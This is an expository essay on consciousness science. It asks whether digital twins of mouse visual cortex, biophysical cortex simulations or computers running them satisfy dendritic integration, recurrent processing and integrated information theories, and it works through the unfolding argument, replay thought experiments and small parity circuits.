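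In 2023, Aru, Larkum and James Shine argued that current AI systems, including large language models, are unlikely to be conscious, partly because they lack features of the thalamocortical system linked to consciousness in mammals. Farisco and colleagues similarly argue that an artificial neuron is a mathematical function far simpler than a pyramidal cell, whose basal dendrites are connected to feedforward processing and apical dendrites to feedback processing. They add that researchers are working on artificial neurons with more of this structure, so the objection applies to the usual designs but not to every possible one.

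Wang and colleagues' twin has the usual design, in which a neuron's readout has no separate place to receive context and no event that can travel from one part of the cell to another. The twin also has no thalamus, since its input goes directly from the model of the eye to the core. Its weights help predict the shape of some cells' dendrites, but the twin never uses those shapes to compute a response.

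The closest equivalents to coupling are the gates in the core's memory blocks. They depend partly on running speed and pupil width, which reflect how alert the mouse is. But the same mixture of visual features, behavioral state and earlier outputs determines both the gates and the new content, whereas a layer 5 cell keeps its two input streams separate until the dendrite and cell body interact. The gates also act on features shared across neurons, while the theory requires coupling within individual cells.

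The twin's training data provide little direct information about apical events. Bast and colleagues defined a burst as three spikes within 30 milliseconds. The time between samples from Wang and colleagues' microscope is much longer than that, so a burst looks much like three separate spikes. Wong Campos et al. (2026) found that voltage was broadly correlated throughout the dendrites of layer 2/3 pyramidal cells, so recordings from those cell bodies may reveal more about the dendrites. But the theory is about layer 5, where the dendrite and cell body can behave quite differently.

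Wang and colleagues recorded only awake mice, so their twin also could not learn what happens when dendrites decouple from cell bodies. Imaging dendrites and cell bodies separately in awake and anesthetized mice would provide the missing data. A perfect twin trained on such data could predict each calcium spike and burst, but the predicted spike would still not cause the predicted burst, because the program would compute both from the shared features.

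### Branches without calcium spikes

Some neurons in the simulations have branching dendrites, which makes the simulations seem more promising, but those dendrites can't produce calcium spikes because the cells are of the perisomatic type. This is true of both the whole-cortex simulation and the branching version of the 2020 V1 model. The V1 model's 2026 successor has no dendrites.

The whole-cortex simulation also lacks the first stage of amplification if it uses the synapse model in the public software. In that model, every spike opens a synapse by the same amount regardless of the dendrite's voltage, so several inputs to one branch can't produce an NMDA spike.

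Bast and colleagues took detailed simulations of a layer 5 cell that could produce calcium spikes and removed the active properties of the apical dendrites. Bursts of three spikes disappeared, but bursts of two remained because input near the cell body could produce them. A simulated cell can therefore fire bursts without the mechanism the theory requires.

Average firing rates would hardly differ between a model that produces bursts of three spikes and one that produces only bursts of two. In Bast and colleagues' anesthetized rats, 89 percent of responses were single spikes, 8 percent were bursts of two and 3 percent were bursts of three, for an average of 1.14 spikes per response. If every burst of three became a burst of two, the average would fall only to 1.11. Bursts of three were 3.7 times as frequent in awake rats touching a pole, so the difference would be larger there but still easy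 to miss. To test a simulation against this theory, modelers need to compare its pattern of bursts, and preferably the voltage in its dendrites, with recordings.

### The missing thalamus and a simulated anesthetic

None of these large simulations includes higher-order thalamus. The filters that drive the V1 models represent only the primary visual thalamus. Whyte and colleagues expect the pulvinar, the higher-order region for vision, to do for visual cortex what POm does for touch cortex. In the whole-cortex simulation, areas can exchange signals directly, but activity can't leave through layer 5, pass through the thalamus and return to the apical dendrites.

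| Requirement | Wang and colleagues' twin | 2020 V1, branching version | Whole-cortex simulation | Whyte and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate compartments for apical dendrite and cell body | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, one of each |
| Calcium spikes in the apical dendrite | No | No | No | Yes, simplified |
| Coupling that changes with thalamic input | No | No | No | Yes |
| Higher-order thalamus in a loop with cortex | No | No | No | Yes, ten cells |

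Modelers could imitate an anesthetic in the existing simulations by reducing the conductance between compartments of the apical dendrite. With a voltage difference of 5 millivolts, lowering the conductance from 20 to 2 nanosiemens would reduce the current from 100 to 10 picoamperes. This would weaken the dendrite's link to the cell body, but it would block signals equally in both directions and would not represent what the drugs do. There would also be little input to block, because signals from the tips of a passive dendrite already reach the cell body only weakly.

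A model with active dendrites would allow a much better test. Anesthetics might decouple a cell by suppressing its calcium or NMDA spikes, by strengthening inhibition of the dendrite, or by changing a leak current that affects how signals spread. A modeler could make each change separately, stimulate the tips of the dendrites as Suzuki and Larkum did, and compare the fading signal with their recordings. A good model should also reproduce the effect of silencing POm in an otherwise awake brain.

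To satisfy the theory, the whole-cortex simulation would need calcium channels near the point where the apical dendrite divides, NMDA receptors on its branches, and metabotropic receptors that can change the coupling. It would also need higher-order thalamus, connected to the cortex in both directions. Feedback synapses would have to be in layer 1 rather than placed at random. Suzuki and Aru point out that within that layer, thalamic fibers end in the upper half and cortical fibers in the lower half.

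None of these additions requires a new kind of simulation, but choosing the parameter values would be difficult. For three reconstructed layer 5 cells, Bast and colleagues found 909,722, 292,151 and 201,028 sets of values that reproduced how such cells respond to injected current. The sets differed greatly in their ion channels and even in how they generated calcium spikes. Bast and colleagues therefore ran a varied sample of the sets and relied only on results that held across the sample. Modelers would have to do something similar for a whole cortex, which would take much more computation.

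### Does the theory need a dendrite or only two inputs?

The theory's supporters describe the mechanism in both functional and anatomical terms. Closer to Truth's *Dendritic integration theory* quotes a 2023 proposal by Aru and colleagues that consciousness may be "synonymous with" the functional integration of two streams of information, which reach different compartments of layer 5 pyramidal cells. The quoted sentence leaves open whether something without such compartments could integrate the streams in the right way.

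If only the function matters, one line of code can give a unit two inputs:

output = sensory input × (1 + coupling × context)

With a sensory input of 10 and a context of 1, the output is 30 when the coupling is 2 and 10 when the coupling is 0. It would be implausible to call a program conscious just because it contains this line, so a supporter of the functional reading has to require more. Suzuki and Aru's account suggests that the coupling should also let activity circulate between cortex and thalamus and produce patterns across the whole brain, since they think this is why coupling matters. Whyte and colleagues' 190-cell model has a loop of this kind but nothing comparable to the patterns of a whole brain.

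On the functional reading, Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network could replace the detailed layer 5 cell it copies, because its inputs include the synapses on the apical dendrite. If every cell in a simulated cortex were such a copy, the copies could still send spikes to one another and to a simulated thalamus, so the loops between them would remain.

The copy would also have to reproduce the change in coupling. A network trained on a cell in its coupled state has learned only how the cell turns inputs into spikes in that state, and it has no receptors that a modeler could block to imitate anesthesia. Researchers would have to train it on both coupled and decoupled cells and give it an extra input for the level of coupling. Otherwise, a brain built from such copies could not lose consciousness in the way the theory describes.

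If the theory requires a dendrite whose activity affects a separate cell body, the digital twin fails even if it predicts every spike. Its hidden units might carry information about calcium spikes, and disabling some of them might have a similar effect to blocking calcium channels, but a researcher would have to demonstrate this. A detailed simulation with active dendrites has the required parts, at least as variables that affect one another.

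The present whole-cortex simulation satisfies the theory poorly on either reading. Its apical dendrite compartments can't produce the calcium spikes that couple context to the cell body. On the functional reading, a cortex built from accurate copies of active neurons would come closer to satisfying the theory, even though it would contain no dendrites.

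## If a twin reproduced cortical activity perfectly, would it matter how?

Suppose researchers built a digital twin of a person's entire cortex. Unlike existing twins, which make large errors, it would correctly predict every neuron's spikes for any sights, sounds and other signals that reached the cortex. It would still compute each neuron's activity from shared features, so no predicted spike would cause another. This difference from a real cortex could matter a great deal if consciousness depends on how neurons produce their activity, but it wouldn't matter if consciousness depends only on the activity itself.

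Even "no prediction error" needs a careful definition, because neurons respond differently each time the same picture is shown. Suppose neuron A fires at random on half the showings, and neuron B fires every time A does, and only then, because A's spike triggers it. The two cells fire together on 50 percent of showings. If a twin made each fire at random half the time, independently of the other, they would fire together on only 25 percent, and anyone who recorded both cells could tell the twin from the brain. The twin could match the brain's statistics by using one random number for both neurons, but in the twin A would still have no effect on B.

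### What inputs and outputs can't distinguish

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, start from a definition of sameness that ignores the inside of a system. Write out(x, w) for the output that a system gives if it starts in state x and receives the sequence of inputs w. Two states x and y are equivalent if

out(x, w) = out(y, w) for every possible w

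For example, suppose a device outputs whether it has received an odd number of 1s so far. If it stores its whole history, it is in one physical state after the inputs 1, 1 and another after 0, 0. Both histories contain an even number of 1s, so the device will produce the same outputs for any later inputs, and the two states are equivalent. All its possible states fall into two groups of equivalent states, "odd" and "even".

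Any other device that always gives the same answers reduces to the same two groups. It might be a circuit with a loop, or a lookup table that lists the right answer for every history. The table needs 8 entries for three inputs and more than a billion for thirty, but size isn't part of the definition. The definition depends only on outputs, so it doesn't distinguish the table from the circuit.

A perfect match to cortical activity would not show whether a twin's network has loops. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains how to unroll a recurrent network into a feedforward one that gives the same outputs, by making a copy of the network for each time step and running every connection to a later stage. Software usually trains recurrent networks in this form, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). Unrolling the recurrent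 core of Wang and colleagues' twin over one of its 70-frame training clips would produce a loop-free network of 70 copies that makes identical predictions.

An unrolled network can run only as many steps as it has copies, so it isn't equivalent to the original on longer input sequences. This may not matter much in practice, since a person's life is finite and a big enough network could cover it.

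### Three parity circuits

Kanai and Ma proposed this definition in earlier work, but they now think it is too weak for consciousness. Their stricter criterion adds interventions, such as forcing an internal unit to 0, and readouts, which are measurements of internal parts. Two states are equivalent only if every intervention, combined with every input sequence, gives the same values at every readout. One system matches another only if their states, interventions and readouts correspond one to one.

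The corresponding parts must also be real parts of the system. If some memory addresses correspond to neuron A, changing their contents must affect the rest of the system as changing neuron A affects the rest of the brain. An observer can't create this correspondence just by labeling the addresses "neuron A".

Three small circuits show what this adds. The first has a single unit, x, which starts at 0 and combines its own value with each new input u:

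x(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

XOR gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. If the unit starts at 0 and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, it becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1, then 1 XOR 0 = 1, then 1 XOR 1 = 0.

The second circuit has no loop. It has three units, each of which computes one answer directly from the inputs:

y1 = u(0)

y2 = u(0) XOR u(1)

y3 = u(0) XOR u(1) XOR u(2)

Applying the first circuit's rule three times gives exactly these formulas, so the two circuits agree on all eight possible sequences of three inputs.

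The third circuit is the unrolled version of the first. It also has three units and no loop, but each unit passes its value to the next:

y1 = u(0), y2 = y1 XOR u(1), y3 = y2 XOR u(2)

The table shows each circuit's three answers to the inputs 1, 0, 1 when an experimenter interferes with the unit that produced the first answer.

| Intervention | Loop | Separate units | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
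| Force the unit to 0 once | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Hold the unit at 0 throughout | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Forcing the looped unit to 0 once changes all three answers, because the later answers depend on the first. Forcing the chain's first unit to 0 once also changes all three, because that unit feeds the second. With separate units, only the first answer changes. The loop uses the same unit at every step, so holding that unit at 0 makes every answer 0. To get the same result from the chain, the experimenter would have to hold all three of its units at 0. Kanai and Ma make this point with a two-variable circuit whose unrolled version has no single part that does the looped part's job over time.

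The predicted neurons of an ideal twin are like the separate units in that every prediction is correct, but changing one doesn't change the others. The chain shows that units can affect one another without loops, since no signal in it ever returns. A twin's core may be full of loops even though its predicted neurons don't affect one another.

Kanai and Ma's criterion doesn't specify which internal parts matter for consciousness. If it included every molecule, only a duplicate of the brain would meet it, so they also offer an approximate version and leave the right level of detail open. They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of internal organization, any system with the same organization has the same consciousness.

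### How much an internal recording adds

An internal recording can be very informative when the outputs reveal nothing. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network of four noisy parity units with a feedforward chain. Both had exactly the same input-output relation at the time of the response. Integrated information, which integrated information theory identifies with consciousness, was 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain.

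Trials that only set the input and read the output could not show which network was which, however many were run. When the researchers also recorded one internal unit, about 17 trials were enough to give odds of 20 to 1. Recording all four units reduced this to about four trials.

When one unit went unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits could produce identical data. Wang and colleagues' recordings could miss similar differences because of the inhibitory neurons they left out.

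Training a network on a task doesn't determine which mechanism it uses, either. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to compute parity, and all reached 100 percent accuracy. Ten of the networks needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

### The unfolding argument

The existence of feedforward equivalents creates a problem for theories that require recurrence. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, directed it at recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. Their argument has four premises:

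- Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rest on what people report.
- For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward one with the same inputs and outputs.
- No experiment can tell the two apart unless it measures their insides.
- Researchers can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because they are trying to find out which activity matters.

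A feedforward equivalent of a person would say that it sees a figure whenever the person would. If a supporter of recurrent processing theory accepts that it is conscious, consciousness doesn't require recurrence and the theory is false. If the supporter denies that it is conscious, no experiment could support the denial, because its reports would all match the person's. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

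They accept that recurrence may accompany consciousness in people. A feedforward network usually needs many more neurons than a recurrent one to do the same job, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. On their view, this is why the brain is recurrent, and a measure of recurrence could be a useful sign of consciousness in patients even though consciousness does not consist of recurrence.

Workspace theory can avoid the argument if it requires only that information become widely available. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next, and other networks can read from any layer. If the theory also requires neurons to sustain their activity by exciting one another, as in the usual account of ignition, the argument applies to it too.

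### Replies to the argument

Supporters of integrated information theory accept that the feedforward equivalent would be unconscious. *Consciousness* (2014) calls it a "perfect" zombie. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, argue that a theory should begin with the structure of experience, which can differ between systems that behave the same way. A camera can fix on a dot on a blank screen as well as a person can, but the person also sees an extended space around the dot.

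In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that this undermines the theory's starting point. The theory relies on people's descriptions of their experience, yet it implies that consciousness has no influence on what people say. This objection is serious for a theory that starts from introspection, but weaker against recurrent processing theory, which Lamme based on the timing of signals in the brain.

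Other critics reject the premise about brain activity. Researchers could first establish that feedback and conscious seeing go together in people who can report what they see, then treat feedback as evidence of consciousness in patients who can't speak. If brain measurements are allowed, the original and its feedforward equivalent are easy to tell apart.

That makes the theories testable in ordinary brains, but such tests don't show whether the feedforward equivalent would be conscious, because in people feedback always occurs together with the functions it serves.

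The problem may also be much wider than recurrence. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe any test of a theory as a comparison between the experience the theory predicts from data about someone's brain and the experience the experimenter infers from a report or other behavior. For example, the theory might predict that a person sees a cat, and the person might say "cat".

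If a theory's predictions about experience are independent of the reports experimenters use to infer it, someone could in principle substitute a machine that gives the same reports but has different insides. The theory would then predict a different experience while the experimenter would infer the same one, so the theory already has a counterexample. If the prediction instead depends strictly on the report, the two can never disagree, and no test could show the theory to be false. Kleiner and Hoel think this dilemma affects most current theories, and that researchers may have to change how they test them.

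Philosophers and scientists disagree about how far the dilemma extends. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies it to functionalist theories, which define mental states by what they do. In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) argues that the necessary substitutes don't exist for a broad class of these theories. If Kleiner and Hoel are right, the unfolding argument is a poor reason to reject recurrence in particular, because a similar argument would count against most alternatives.

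### A tollbooth with and without feedback

Feedforward equivalents are not always too large to be relevant. Hanson and Walker (2020) demonstrate this in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* with a small circuit that controls a tollbooth, which lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. The circuit needs eight internal states to keep count, which three bits can represent.

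They designed one version with feedback between the bits and one without. Both have three bits and go through the same eight states, so they need the same amount of memory. The only choice that matters is which pattern of bits stands for which state.

For example, in ordinary binary counting, the lowest bit flips with every coin, the middle bit flips if the lowest is 1, and the highest flips if both the others are 1. Each bit's next value depends on its own current value and those of any lower bits, so influence between bits runs only from lower to higher. If a designer instead assigns the eight bit patterns to the eight states in a jumbled order, each bit's next value may depend on all the others, and influence can run in both directions.

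Hanson and Walker conclude that integrated information theory is either wrong or impossible to refute, depending on the level at which an experimenter judges consciousness. If the experimenter uses only the eight states and the movement of the barrier, the two circuits should be equally conscious, and the theory is wrong because it predicts that they differ. If the experimenter uses the pattern of bits, the judgment depends on the same facts as the theory's prediction, so no test could refute the theory.

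This example is a closer analogy for a twin and a brain than the comparison of whole people, because it matches internal states as well as behavior. Two systems can go through corresponding sequences of states and still differ in which parts influence which.

### When the outputs are neural activity

Doerig and colleagues' argument depends on reports of experience, such as a claim to see a figure. A twin of visual cortex makes no reports, so an experimenter who thinks it is unconscious isn't contradicting any of the usual evidence for consciousness.

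The unfolding argument becomes relevant again with an ideal twin of the whole cortex. Such a twin would predict the activity of the cells that control speech, so engineers could connect those predictions to a loudspeaker and hear what the person would have said. The twin's core could be an unrolled network without loops, and its spoken reports would still match the person's, as the argument requires.

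An ideal twin would also weaken the reply that appeals to brain activity. If experimenters accept a recording of V1 as evidence, the twin can produce a matching one. They could still object that the twin's recording is a list of predictions, whereas the person's comes from cells that affect one another. But this objection depends on what causes the activity, so the recording alone can't support it.

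Interventions are harder for the twin to match. Doerig and colleagues count electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain as another input, because an equivalent network could receive it too. Researchers could extend a twin in the same way, by training it on silencing experiments with an extra input that indicates whether LM is silent. It might then correctly predict V1's weaker response to a figure.

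The extended twin would pass a test that compares its predictions with the effects of silencing. It would still fail Kanai and Ma's criterion, which requires intervening on the corresponding part of the model, because its predicted LM activity does not influence its predicted V1 activity.

Doerig and colleagues' argument comes closest to a digital twin in a case where the outputs are spikes. They imagine a surgeon replacing a person's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that receives and sends out the same spikes as the original tissue. The rest of the brain can't detect the change, so the person still says that the rain sounds pleasant.

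Wang and colleagues' twin couldn't serve as such an implant even if its predictions were perfect. Its inputs are film, gaze and running speed, whereas an implant in visual cortex would have to receive spikes from the thalamus and from other areas that send feedback, then send spikes along thousands of separate fibers in time for the next cells to use them. A twin redesigned to do this could form real loops with the rest of the brain, although the simulated versions of the replaced neurons would still have no effect on one another inside it.

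### Replaying a recording

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) use a thought experiment about living neurons to examine whether the right activity is enough for consciousness. They imagine that researchers record every spike in a participant's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. The researchers then replay the recording in the same neurons, using a device called a voltage clamp to make each cell follow its recorded voltage and override any other input.

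Each neuron fires exactly as before, and the participant presses the button again. In the original experience, a spike in neuron A helped make neuron B fire. During the replay, the device causes both spikes, and A does not influence B.

Someone who thinks that spikes cause consciousness should say that the participant sees green again. But the researchers can use light to block all the synapses without changing any spikes, because the synapses no longer influence them. Next, they can cut out the visual cortex and continue the replay in the separated tissue. After enough cuts, the brain is a collection of scattered neurons, each firing on schedule. Gidon and colleagues argue that one must either accept that these scattered neurons have a conscious experience or give up the claim that their firing causes it.

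They suggest that if feedback's only role is to make certain neurons fire, Lamme's recurrent processing theory gives no reason to deny consciousness at any step. But if the theory requires areas to influence one another, the participant loses consciousness as soon as the replay begins, even though her spikes are the same. I find the second reading more natural because the theory is about an exchange between areas, which the replay stops.

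An ideal twin resembles the replay because something outside the neurons determines all their activity, namely the shared features in the twin and the recording in the replay. If the replay isn't conscious because its neurons don't affect one another, the same reason counts against the twin.

But a replay can produce only the activity it has stored. If the light turns red, the clamped neurons still fire as they did for green, whereas an ideal twin would produce the activity that red light causes. Unlike the replay, the twin therefore preserves how neural activity depends on what the person sees. Kanai and Ma's simplest example, a device that plays back one stored sequence of outputs, lacks this kind of dependence and so fails even their weaker definition. The twin meets that definition but fails the stricter one.

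The replay's one advantage over the twin is that its neurons are alive and really fire. A biological naturalist might care more about this than about the twin's flexibility.

### When the replay does nothing

A follow-up, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), raises a harder problem with a simulation of five cortical neurons that excite one another and receive signals from two input cells. Green light activates both input cells, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates at most one input cell, and only one neuron fires.

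The researchers recorded the response to green and replayed it with a simulated voltage clamp, which measures each neuron's voltage and injects current only if the voltage differs from the recording. When they showed red light during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed green light, the voltages already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current.

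In the green case, the neurons caused one another's firing as usual. But the network couldn't have responded differently, because the clamp would have corrected any departure from the recording. If consciousness depends on how a system would respond to other inputs, switching on the clamp might remove it, even though the clamp didn't change the neurons' activity. The researchers take this as a challenge to the view that consciousness arises from computation.

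Kanai and Ma say that idle machinery shouldn't count when it only gives a system abilities it isn't using, so they might ignore the idle clamp. But their criterion also depends on how the system responds to interventions, and the clamp would cancel those responses, so it isn't clear that they can. An ideal twin avoids this puzzle because it responds correctly to other stimuli and its neurons don't cause one another's activity in any case.

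### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that a brain could stay conscious if its material changed keeps the connections between neurons, which the replay removes. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) describes a version that the philosopher David Chalmers popularized. In it, tiny machines replace a person's neurons one by one with electronic surrogates. Each surrogate responds to incoming signals exactly as the original neuron did, so the person behaves normally throughout.

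The person's consciousness might vanish suddenly, in which case replacing a single neuron would make the difference between full experience and none. It might fade, in which case the person would at some stage have only a dim experience of red while sincerely insisting that it was vivid. Or it might persist, which Chalmers considers the most plausible. The argument doesn't refute supporters of integrated information theory, who choose fading, but they have to accept that someone could be sincerely wrong about their own experience in this way.

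The argument works best if each surrogate takes over a neuron's place in the circuit. Suppose neuron A makes B fire, and B makes C fire. A surrogate for B fires when A's spike arrives and sends its own spike to C. If an experimenter silences A, the surrogate and C both fall silent, as B and C would have before the replacement. A model like Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network copy of a pyramidal cell could serve as a surrogate.

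A digital twin could also replace neurons one at a time, but a device in place of B would compute B's activity from the film the person is watching, not from A's spikes. As long as nobody interferes, the device fires at the right moments and C responds normally. If an experimenter silences A, the device keeps firing, and so does C. Once such devices have replaced all the neurons, none of them affects any other.

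| System | Right activity for the original stimulus | Right activity for new stimuli | Neurons affect one another as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recording | Yes | No | No |
| Ideal twin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electronic surrogate for each neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person would also keep saying "I see red" during this second kind of replacement, but the report would gradually lose its connection with the rest of the brain. With surrogates, activity in the visual areas still leads to the words. With the twin's devices, the program computes the activity of the speech cells directly from the film, so the person would say the same thing even if every visual neuron were silent. Likewise, the participant in the replay presses the button whatever happens in her visual cortex. Chalmers's gradual replacement argument therefore supports consciousness in a network of surrogates but gives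 little support to consciousness in a twin of the whole cortex.

Shanahan also describes a version in which the surrogates run on an external computer. As surrogates replace more neurons, the connections between those neurons also move to the computer, until the whole network is software. One simulated neuron would still make another fire, as in a biophysical simulation.

Theories differ in how much of the cortex a surrogate could replace without omitting something important. If recurrent processing theory requires only an exchange of signals between areas, one device could replace all of V1 and another all of LM, provided they sent signals to each other. A single device replacing both areas could omit that exchange. Dendritic integration theory, read strictly, would rule out even a surrogate for one neuron if it had no separate dendrite.

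## Does a mechanism count when it runs as software?

Suppose modelers build a complete biophysical simulation of a person's brain, including every channel, synapse and glial cell. Its dendrites produce calcium spikes, and its feedback reaches the right branches. The program would include every part that dendritic integration theory and the feedback theories require, but only as numbers in a computer's memory.

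In a real dendrite, a voltage difference between neighboring stretches of the branch drives a current between them. In the simulation, a processor multiplies the voltage difference by the conductance and stores the result, and no such current needs to flow. The stored number then changes the numbers that represent the two voltages, much as the current changes the voltages themselves. Theories of consciousness differ on whether that is enough for the simulated mechanism to count.

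### A simulated storm wets nothing

A common objection is that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch make the same point in *Consciousness*, where they note that simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

A simulated storm wets nothing because wetness depends on what water does to the things it touches. But a simulated calculator really adds 7 and 5, and a simulated chess player can really beat its opponent, because addition and chess depend on the pattern of steps, not the material. The storm analogy assumes that consciousness is like wetness rather than addition, which is the point in dispute. A simulated brain's ability to move a real body wouldn't support the view that it could be conscious, because a weather program connected to a sprinkler could also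 wet a lawn, but the water would come from the sprinkler.

Kanai and Ma reply that simulated water can do inside a simulated world what water does in ours, such as make a virtual body float or dissolve virtual salt. This is a good reply if consciousness consists of such relations between parts. It won't persuade anyone who thinks that consciousness requires a particular physical process, because the simulation might lack that process just as it lacks real water.

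They also separate four relations that the word "simulation" runs together:

- A machine externally simulates a brain if an observer can read its numbers as voltages and spikes.
- It implements the brain's computation if its states follow the same rules for all the relevant inputs and disturbances, and not only on one recorded occasion.
- It intrinsically realizes the computation if those states are also real divisions in the machine, which make a difference to how it behaves, rather than groups that an observer picked out.
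- It duplicates the brain if it has the same physical makeup as well.

The storm analogy shows that external simulation isn't duplication, which nobody disputes. Kanai and Ma think that if consciousness is a kind of computation, intrinsic realization is what matters. An opponent who wants to rule out a conscious simulation has to say what a brain has besides computation, and integrated information theory and biological naturalism differ on what that is.

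### What integrated information theory measures

Integrated information theory starts from experience, whereas most theories start from the brain and look for the process that produces experience. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) list five properties that they think every possible experience has, and translate each into a requirement on the physical system behind the experience.

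| Property | In an experience | In a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it | The parts affect one another within the system |
| Information | It is this particular experience | The present state specifies particular causes and effects |
| Integration | It is one whole, so the two sides of a room appear together | The system's causes and effects don't reduce to those of separate parts |
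| Exclusion | It has a border and contains no more and no less | One definite set of parts qualifies |
| Composition | It has a structure, such as a hand attached to a body | Groups of parts have causes and effects that overlap |

According to the theory, an experience is identical to the whole structure of causes and effects that such a system specifies. To find that structure, a researcher would have to intervene on the system's parts, because predicting its behavior isn't enough.

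A small calculation shows how the theory tests for integration. Take two units, A and B, that are each on (1) or off (0), and suppose that A is on and B is off. If each unit copies the other, A will be off and B on at the next step, with a probability of 1. Now cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss decide B's value. The probability of the same outcome falls to 0.5. A simplified version of the measure is

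integration = p × log₂(p / p(cut))

where p is the probability before the cut and p(cut) the probability after it. Here it equals 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1. The theory considers every way of cutting the system in two and uses the cut that does the least damage. It also makes a similar calculation for the system's past causes.

If B copies A but A only keeps its own value, B has no effect on A. Cutting that direction changes nothing, so p(cut) is also 1 and the integration is log₂(1) = 0. This is why a purely feedforward system scores zero, however complicated it is, as does any system with a part that drives the rest and receives nothing back.

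Many overlapping sets of parts may score above zero, but under exclusion only the one with the highest score, which supporters call a complex, counts as conscious. If A and B together score 1 and adding a third unit lowers the score to 0.4, the third unit isn't part of the conscious system.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) applies the full measure to three coin counters, each made of three on-off units. All three give the same outputs and go through corresponding states, like the tollbooth circuits that Hanson and Walker compared. But in one, unit A sends signals to B and C but receives none from them, so the counter as a whole scores zero and divides into two smaller complexes.

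### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues asked in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025) what happens when a computer simulates a system that the theory counts as conscious. They compared pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that exactly reproduces the other's function. It keeps its instructions in memory, and changing them lets it simulate something else.

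*Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives an example in which a computer with 117 logic gates simulates a system with four. The four gates of the original system form a single complex. The computer as a whole has zero integrated information and divides into fragments, which are the same whatever it simulates.

Suppose that Q copies P. In the original system, a wire runs from P to Q, and switching P on switches Q on at the next step. In a stored-program computer, one bit of memory stands for P and another for Q. The machine reads the bit for P, then executes an instruction that writes its value into the bit for Q. Switching on the bit for P still switches on the bit for Q, but it takes several steps and uses circuits that also handle every other bit.

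The computer does quite well on an ordinary perturbation test. If an experimenter changes the part of memory that stands for P, everything that depends on P changes as it should. A digital twin's predicted neurons would fail that test. The computer still doesn't qualify under integrated information theory, because the theory's measure applies to the physical gates, not to the bits' roles in the program.

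The clock in an ordinary computer sends timing signals to the other circuits but receives nothing back, so any set of parts that includes it has zero integrated information. Tononi and Koch suspect that the rest of the machine would do little better, breaking into many tiny complexes, because each element in a digital circuit connects to very few others, whereas a cortical neuron receives thousands of synapses.

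Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate human behavior, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without having human experience. Their result is exact for the small systems they analyzed, but extending it to a supercomputer is less certain because nobody can compute integrated information for billions of transistors. Supporters have become more confident about this extension. In 2014, Tononi and Koch only suspected that a computer wouldn't form a large complex, whereas Tononi and Boly say that one can already prove from the theory that present-day computers would not share our experience. The conclusion holds only if the theory is true.

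### The same processors, the same verdict

Under this theory, it makes no difference whether a computer runs a digital twin or a biophysical simulation. Their internal steps differ, but both programs run on the same transistors with the same wiring. Adding feedback, active dendrites or a thalamus to the simulation would change the program but not the wiring. Albantakis and Tononi say that a computer would probably break into parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs.

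Tononi and Koch write that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". They write "next to nothing" rather than "nothing" because the small complexes in the hardware would each have a trace of integrated information. But the machine would also have such traces while running a spreadsheet, so they don't come from simulating the cortex.

Different hardware could change the answer, since the theory doesn't require living cells. Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. An engineer could build one by giving every compartment a real capacitor, every channel a real conductance and every synapse its own connection. The membrane equation would then describe charge moving through the circuit rather than instructions for updating a number.

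Building the digital twin in hardware would help it much less. Its recurrent core could become a circuit with physical loops, which might form a complex. The predicted neurons could not belong to that complex because they receive signals from the core but send none back. If such a device had an experience, the experience would have the structure of the core's artificial features, and nobody has shown that the causes and effects of those features resemble those of a cortex.

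Neuromorphic chips, whose hardware borrows features of the nervous system, are a step towards the engineer's circuit. Some send spikes between their elements, and others use continuous voltages. But a neuromorphic chip doesn't necessarily have the right structure. If it saves space by using one circuit to calculate many neurons in turn, those neurons share their physical parts, and the objection to the ordinary computer could apply to the chip too.

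### Are transistors the right parts to measure?

Kanai and Ma agree with integrated information theory that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself, but they question how the theory's supporters divide a system into parts. Engineers divide a computer into gates and transistors, but another division, perhaps into combinations of many hardware elements, might better capture the machine's own organization. If the variables of a simulated neuron formed such a division, the theory's measure of integrated information could give a different result than it does for gates and transistors.

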